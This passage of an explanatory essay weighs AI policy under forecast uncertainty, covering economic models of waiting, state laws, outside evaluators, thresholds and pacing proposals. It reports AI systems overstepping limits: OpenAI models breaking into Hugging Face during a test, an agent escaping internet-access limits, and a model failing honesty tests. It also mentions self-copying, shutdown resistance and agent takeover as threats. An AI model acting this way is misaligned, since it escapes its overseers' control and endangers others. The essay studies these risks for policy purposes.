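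In the worked case, a pause might never end, which would leave the company with nothing. Waiting for a perfect test is still better than releasing now as long as the chance of this is below 72 per cent, because waiting is worth 72 if the pause ends and releasing now is worth only 20. If waiting were worth only 23, as with the weakest tests in the table, a 15 per cent chance of a permanent ban would make releasing now the better choice.

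So people need to compare what each choice would make impossible, rather than only pointing out that a release is irreversible. Extinction would be permanent, while a legislature can usually repeal a bad law, though that may take years and the law may have powerful defenders by then.

### Where the knowledge comes from

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman apply option value to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, in which case some sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. As time passes without bad news, people become more confident that it is safe. In the paper's numerical example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared, they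 lower that chance to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a transformative technology should be adopted slowly at first and then faster, starting in the sectors where it could do the least harm. Private firms would adopt it too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

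They also find that a better technology can justify slower adoption. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60. They explain that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible losses grow along with the benefits.

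The size of this effect depends heavily on how fast the damage is assumed to grow. The example discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, so permanent damage that grows at 3.8 per cent a year counts as 500 times its first year's amount, while damage that grows at 2.6 per cent counts as only about 71 times. The model also stops working if growth reaches the discount rate, so it doesn't work for growth of 30 per cent a year, the benchmark that Halperin uses for transformative AI. The general advice to go gradually seems more reliable than the model's dates.

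The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks this is often wrong. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists his examples: misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests can't show, for example, how millions of students will change their habits.

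Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which wider use makes hidden harm easier to notice. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each period and, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of damage in each period it is used. Without learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If one period of full use would reveal whether it is harmful, and they could then withdraw it, they should adopt it at any chance below about 39 per cent, with the second period weighted at 0.9. Between those two thresholds, they accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what they will learn.

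If they can't withdraw it, they should adopt it in only some of its possible uses. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent should adopt it in about 69 per cent of uses instead of all of them. Someone who puts that chance at 27 per cent should adopt it in about 45 per cent of uses instead of none. These figures come from the payoff equations in Gans's draft, because at least one of its printed thresholds has the wrong sign. The table shows the general pattern.

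| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| By testing it, or just with time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

Gans's weakest assumption is that people survive the harm and notice it in time to respond. He is mainly concerned with today's systems, and says that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI. The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to. Finding out whether AI tutors make students lazy probably requires putting some in schools, but specialists can test whether a model helps design a biological weapon before anyone else gets access to it.

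### When only the company learns

In both models, regulators learn as much as everyone else. In practice, a company knows more about its own systems than regulators do and has reasons to withhold bad news. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask which rule best protects the public when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything.

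They recommend charging a company a fixed fee to take part in risky research, not taxing that research further up to a limit, and making the company stop at the limit however confident it is. Below the limit, the company keeps all its usual reasons to stop if it finds something alarming, whereas a subsidy might tempt it to continue. The regulator can move the limit as its own evidence changes, but shouldn't move it just because the company says it has learned that the technology is safe.

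The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose another step of research brings everyone 1 unit if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 20 units, of which the company bears only 5. The company will continue while it thinks the chance of harm is below about 17 per cent, although society would want it to stop above 5 per cent. If no accident happens, the company may go on believing that the chance is 16 per cent and take one step after another. At that chance, each step has an expected gain of 0.04 units for the company and an expected loss of more than 2 for society. A moderate tax on each step may not solve the problem, because in the worst case the company becomes just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue.

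This is a good argument for limits that don't depend on a company's own assurances. But the model includes only one company, and a regulator who can measure how far its research has gone. An AI regulator might limit the computing power used for training, but better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips. A limit that binds only one of several rivals may also only change who gets there first. And because the rule is designed to give the best result in the worst case, it may, like other rules of that type, give up large benefits in more likely cases.

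### How much danger the benefits can justify

The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk faster growth would be worth, without considering what people could learn by waiting. Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 per cent richer but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of dying is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so they should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent and they should not use it.

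As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have faced a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

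Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept in return for different benefits.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is hardly worth more than fast growth, because people run out of valuable things to do with the money. But a longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer, because they are accepting some risk of death in exchange for more years of life. So two people who agree about every risk could still disagree about AI if one hopes it will bring wealth and the other hopes it will cure ageing.

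The model's weakest assumption is that people can't make AI safer by waiting. Jones admits this and says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though many would disagree. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to consider pauses that improve safety. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that a pause is the best choice in some cases after all. Results that a coding error can change this much are a poor basis for a precise policy.

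Bostrom's 2026 paper considers waiting as an option. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He supposes that superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching it would lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

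If safety improves with time, people should often wait to launch. In this model, they have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in each year of delay. Suppose the risk of a fatal launch starts at 50 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it removes half each year, the best delay is about four years. If it removes only a hundredth, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Bostrom's tables show the same pattern, with delays usually under ten years.

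He then suggests that safety research will progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. The length of the pause should depend on test results. In one version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average estimate starts at 50 per cent and, if nothing else changes, falls to about 20 after a single pass or rises to about 80 after a single failure. So a company should decide in advance how it will respond to results, instead of fixing a release date.

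This plan is doubtful because it assumes that a system is safe to study as long as the company hasn't released it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a more capable system could cause a disaster while researchers were still studying it. The plan also needs a company far enough ahead to stop for months just when its product is most valuable. Bostrom himself says that testing is worthwhile only if the people in charge will act on the results.

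The 97 per cent figure depends even more on whose interests count. In the forum post presenting the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the choice from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but set this aside. Including future generations could justify a far longer delay, as his earlier work argued. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and so has much to gain from longer life, replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

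Jones and Bostrom both work out what would be best if people could decide together. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* rightly calls that condition "a big if". An elderly billionaire and a young parent would choose different dates, and neither controls the laboratories.

### Too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While any technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools. If it becomes clear in ten years that pupils learn less with them, teachers may already have rebuilt their lessons around the models.

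Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct if people turn out to have misjudged them, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he didn't think would solve this problem. Gans similarly suggests funding several AI designs even if one dominates the market, so that regulators have an alternative if the leading design proves harmful.

The International AI Safety Report describes a similar problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready. *Radical Optionality* adds that AI can advance considerably within months, so governments have less time to learn than they had with earlier technologies. It argues that both optimists and pessimists should want governments to build up their ability to regulate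 AI now.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether a warning comes before the harm. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some danger is real. A protective measure costs 5 units and works fully if it is in place beforehand, while the harm without it is 100 units. A government that acts now pays 5 whether or not the danger is real. One that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real and 5 if a warning comes in time, but loses 100 if the harm comes first. Waiting is cheaper on average only if, should the danger be real, the chance of the harm coming before a warning is below about 21 per cent. The government should act now unless it can rely on a warning, even though the measure will probably prove unnecessary.

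"Let's wait for more evidence" can describe opposite policies. A company that holds back a finished system while outsiders test it is being cautious, because it gives up income to make a disaster less likely. A government that delays a rule while companies keep releasing systems leaves AI on its current course, which is inaction. Delay may still be right if the likely harms are small or easy to undo, or if the rule would be hard to repeal. But the government gets no option value from waiting unless someone is gathering the evidence.

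A government can also wait cautiously by paying for independent tests, requiring companies to report accidents, and making an if-then commitment about which results would lead it to act. These measures take money and effort now, but they make a timely warning more likely. If no possible result would change what the government does, though, waiting for the tests delays its decision without improving it.

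## Measures that do not depend on an accurate forecast

Engineers can't say when the next earthquake will hit Tokyo, but they know roughly how hard the ground can shake, and they design buildings to withstand it. Several measures for AI are similarly meant to do some good whenever the danger arrives. All still require some forecasting. Most need an estimate of how fast AI is improving, and some need a guess about which problem will come first. Both are easier to provide than a date for superintelligence.

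### Finding out sooner

Governments caught in the evidence dilemma can at least make companies produce evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that try to do this. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the Act covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The quarterly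 summary may be the most useful requirement, because a company's strongest models are often unreleased.

Such a law helps only if someone in the company notices an incident, the company reports it, and an official who understands the report can act on it. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the company decides that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so, so a company that watches its agents poorly will have less to report. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. The main duties listed in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) are all to assess, publish, register or report, so a company could comply fully and still release a model even if its reports alarm everyone who reads them.

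Illinois will also require independent audits under SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes them as audits of safety compliance. If the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

Outside evaluators can look further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk teams. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical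 and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic under earlier arrangements. In May, it found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then spent 11 weeks with internal data and published two reports on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said they had not, and without the review the public would have had only the company's answer.

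Readers can't check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, and if so, the best evidence of the danger should not be published and the public has to trust the evaluator.

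That makes the evaluator's independence very important, and nobody has settled how to secure it. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities turned out to be nearly worthless. The evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. But a small team could still make a lab more honest, just as people fill in their tax returns more honestly because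 the tax office might examine them, even though it examines only a few.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, extends outside audits to most of the leading American laboratories. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may audit or what counts as independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. The Accord does leave these terms undefined, though Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter definitions.

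### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment needs a measurable indicator, a threshold, a response, and someone to check. For example, a company could promise that if an AI agent copies itself to another computer in more than one in 20 sealed tests, the company will keep the agent off the internet until outsiders have approved its containment. People can support this promise whether they think the chance of this happening by 2030 is 1 per cent or 60 per cent. The sceptic's expected loss is only 1 per cent of what would be lost if the response were triggered. Both have to agree on what would be alarming, but not on when it will happen. The worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023 came close to such an agreement when they chose self-copying and resistance to shutdown as one of their best cruxes.

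Competition makes these promises hard to keep. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. News reports at the time said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This may be reasonable if careless rivals would carry on. But several companies are likely to reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, and then none of them will have a significant lead.

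The new policy still has thresholds, including the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold. According to its filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A system card dated the day before said that its newest model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other where the research is heading.

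So a commitment meant to reduce the need for forecasts took effect because of a forecast. That is sensible if the preparations take months. But it gives the company a lot of discretion, because outsiders can't easily check its expectations, and a company facing more competition might make a more convenient forecast.

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. The delay suggests that some preparations were unfinished when the threshold was reached. If task length doubles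 every four months, a six-week delay leaves it about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise have been.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Amodei later named the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work, including training, after an agent got past the limits on its internet access. The company has since resumed training, but only after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

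In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). This is good evidence that test results can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do if the sacrifice were large, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only seven weeks later. OpenAI rated that model "High" for AI self-improvement and responded with more monitoring and stricter filters (InfoCity 2026, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*). This case had an indicator, a threshold and a response, but OpenAI chose all three and rated the model itself.

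### False alarms

A threshold can also trigger when nothing is wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's task horizon overstates what AI can do in messy, real work. The horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a government that relied on the chart would act too early.

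Suppose one in 20 new models is dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 45 dangerous ones and 190 harmless ones, so about four out of five alarms are false. Requiring a second, independent test of equal accuracy to agree would raise the share of true alarms from 19 to 52 per cent. But it would also raise the number of dangerous models missed from five to nearly ten.

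Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the response itself does. If a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, an alarm that is right 19 per cent of the time justifies a fully effective measure that does 5 units of harm, but not a halt that does 50. It therefore makes sense to attach mild responses, such as closer monitoring, to the early thresholds, and drastic ones to thresholds with stronger evidence behind them. Too many false alarms can still do harm, because people stop responding to them.

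### How far ahead a threshold must be

A threshold must also leave enough time to respond. If task length doubles every d months and a rule takes m months to take effect, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) before it does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, task length would double 4.5 times, growing about 23-fold, before a rule that takes 18 months came into effect. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as seven months, which would mean about sixfold growth over the same period.

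Suppose a government wants a rule in force by the time AI can handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. The table shows the length of the tasks AI can handle when the government has to start work on the rule.

| Time until the rule takes effect | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Start at | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 23-fold | 1.8 hours | 5.9-fold | 6.7 hours |
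| 9 months | 4.8-fold | 8.4 hours | 2.4-fold | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 24 hours | 1.3-fold | 30 hours |

METR's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes with 50 per cent success, passed 1.8 hours during 2025. Few legislators would have believed then that 40-hour tasks were coming soon. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect about nine months later, more than 18 months after the legislature passed the first version.

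This kind of threshold does need a forecast, but only of the rate of progress. A government might expect the length of tasks AI can handle to double every seven months, and start work on the rule when that length reaches 6.7 hours. If it actually doubles every four months, the rule will arrive almost eight months late, when AI can handle tasks of about 150 hours. If the government instead expects four months and starts at 1.8 hours, but the true figure is seven, the rule will arrive more than a year early. People would be regulated unnecessarily for that year, and the rule's authors would be guessing about systems that don't exist yet.

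Responding faster makes these errors much smaller. If legislators write the rule in advance and let an agency bring it into force within three months, the same mistake about the doubling time makes the rule only about six weeks late. Preparation can therefore make up for some of the inaccuracy in forecasts. However, an agency with that power could use it too readily, so the legislature would need to specify what evidence the agency must have before acting.

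The indicator also has to remain measurable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks to its suite, and also tasks that require judgement, which models do worse at. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI might therefore cross a threshold based only on coding long before it could run a research programme, and it might become dangerous at hacking without crossing a threshold based only on judgement.

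### Slowing the loop

If rules can't keep up with AI, another option is to slow AI down. In their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the researchers asked governments only to prepare for this. In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace now in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

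Amodei argues that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently and researchers could have learned little from a pause. Today's agents misbehave in ways that people can study. But part of his case is a forecast, since he worries that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who rejects that forecast might still accept embedded evaluators, but would have less reason to slow development.

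*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for a law but still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The law would let government agencies or authorised third parties block unsafe models. It would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

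The waiting period is the part that depends least on a forecast. With a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model helps to build the next can add at most about four models a year, even if training takes no time. With 60 days the limit is six, and with 14 days it is 26. The rule sets a minimum for what Forethought calls the generation time, and it does little harm if recursive self-improvement never happens. But it doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last, and someone has to decide which models count as new frontier models. Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly slow a laboratory that needs months to train each model.

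One company's restraint does little if the others continue. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, while Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. The American government has shown little interest in forcing everyone to slow down together. In late September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the Accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. However, he agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

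Some opponents of the proposals want stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best safety practices are far from adequate, so companies racing to match them won't be enough.

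Others fear that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that rules only firms with large legal teams can satisfy will keep newcomers out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was asking for AI development to slow down while his own company was in the lead and preparing to sell shares. Karpf wants regulation but doesn't want the industry to design it.

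These are good reasons to look closely at who gains from each rule. New York partly addresses the worry about newcomers by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. The exemption doesn't address Le Pogam's other objection. An agency that can block a model could protect a favoured company or punish a critic, so it would need published criteria and a court that can overrule it.

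| Measure | Who checks | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office | In force from 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors | In force from the start of 2027 |
| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
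| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR | At work since October |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Anthropic | Wait in effect; training due to start in January |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Over; models trained without internet access |
| 60- to 90-day wait by law | A government agency | A proposal to Congress |

### The time before a capability spreads

The first system with a new capability usually belongs to a rich company. Others catch up as methods improve and chips get cheaper. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She recommended using this time to build defences, because trying to stop the capability from ever spreading would probably fail and would require very intrusive controls.

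If evaluators find that a new model can discover serious faults in widely used software, its developer could give the model to the software's maintainers so they can repair the faults before criminals have a comparable model. If a model can help people make biological weapons, governments could use the buffer before similar models become widely available to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Nobody has to predict when either capability will appear, because the buffer begins when someone finds the capability.

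People do need to know how long the buffer will last. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls threefold a year. The cost will reach $10 million, which many more groups can afford, in about four years, or in two if it falls tenfold a year. The time could be much shorter if a well-funded rival publishes its model for anyone to download. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and several Chinese companies publish their models. A rule that takes 18 months to put in place would come after a buffer of that length had ended. Software companies can repair a web browser in days, but hospitals and power stations keep some equipment for decades.

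Secrecy also shortens the buffer. METR's assessment of Anthropic included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. If a company tells nobody what such a model can do, defenders can't use the months before its release to prepare. New York's quarterly summaries of internal risks could give them some of that time back if the state passes on the warnings.

A buffer also does not protect against the first system. If a model escapes its laboratory's control, or a spy steals it, the harm can begin before the capability has spread to anyone else.

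### Withstanding surprises

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with unexpected developments. They would put many defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can check the sender and where the links lead. The filter works whether a person or an AI wrote the email, and regardless of which company made the AI.

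Resilience also includes recovering quickly. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computer system for 20 days, or for only three if the hospital has tested backups that attackers can't reach. The backups then prevent 17 days of downtime per attack. If they cost as much per decade as ten days of downtime, they are worth buying if the hospital expects more than about six attacks a century. Its managers can disagree widely about how AI will change the number of attacks and still reach the same decision.

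Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to support incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and employ more people who understand AI. Most of this would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. They favour wide access to AI too, partly so that defenders have good tools. This form of resilience conflicts with adaptation buffers, because publishing a powerful model gives it to defenders and attackers on the same day. Whether access or a buffer matters more depends on the capability. Software maintainers can use a fault-finding model to fix their own programs, but nobody can quickly make everyone resistant to a new virus.

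Resilience is the right response to harms people can recover from. Backups don't help after extinction, and stronger institutions may not help against a system that can deceive or disable them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system is unlikely, so their confidence that resilience is enough depends partly on their forecast.

### Work that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the normal speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Governments that need years to write a treaty would face new problems before they had dealt with earlier ones.

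MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can be left to future AI systems, which should be much better and faster at solving them. But a problem needs work now if it may arrive before those systems do, if its solution takes a long time to put in place, or if the chance to act may be gone by then. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, and later advice would not persuade it to give the power back, so safeguards have to exist beforehand.

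Some agreements are also easier to reach early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement on who may claim resources in space. While no country knows which of them will be able to take those resources, each has a reason to accept fair terms. A country already far ahead has much less to gain from sharing.

Choosing this work requires predicting the order of events, but not their dates. Someone has to judge whether AI will be able to help a coup before it can help prevent one, and that judgement could be wrong. Rules written early can also make mistakes last. A law on the rights of digital minds, written before anyone knows whether such minds can suffer, might protect machines that feel nothing or deny protection to ones that do feel. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the law expire after five years unless they renew it, although five years would be a very long time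 if events moved at ten times the normal pace.
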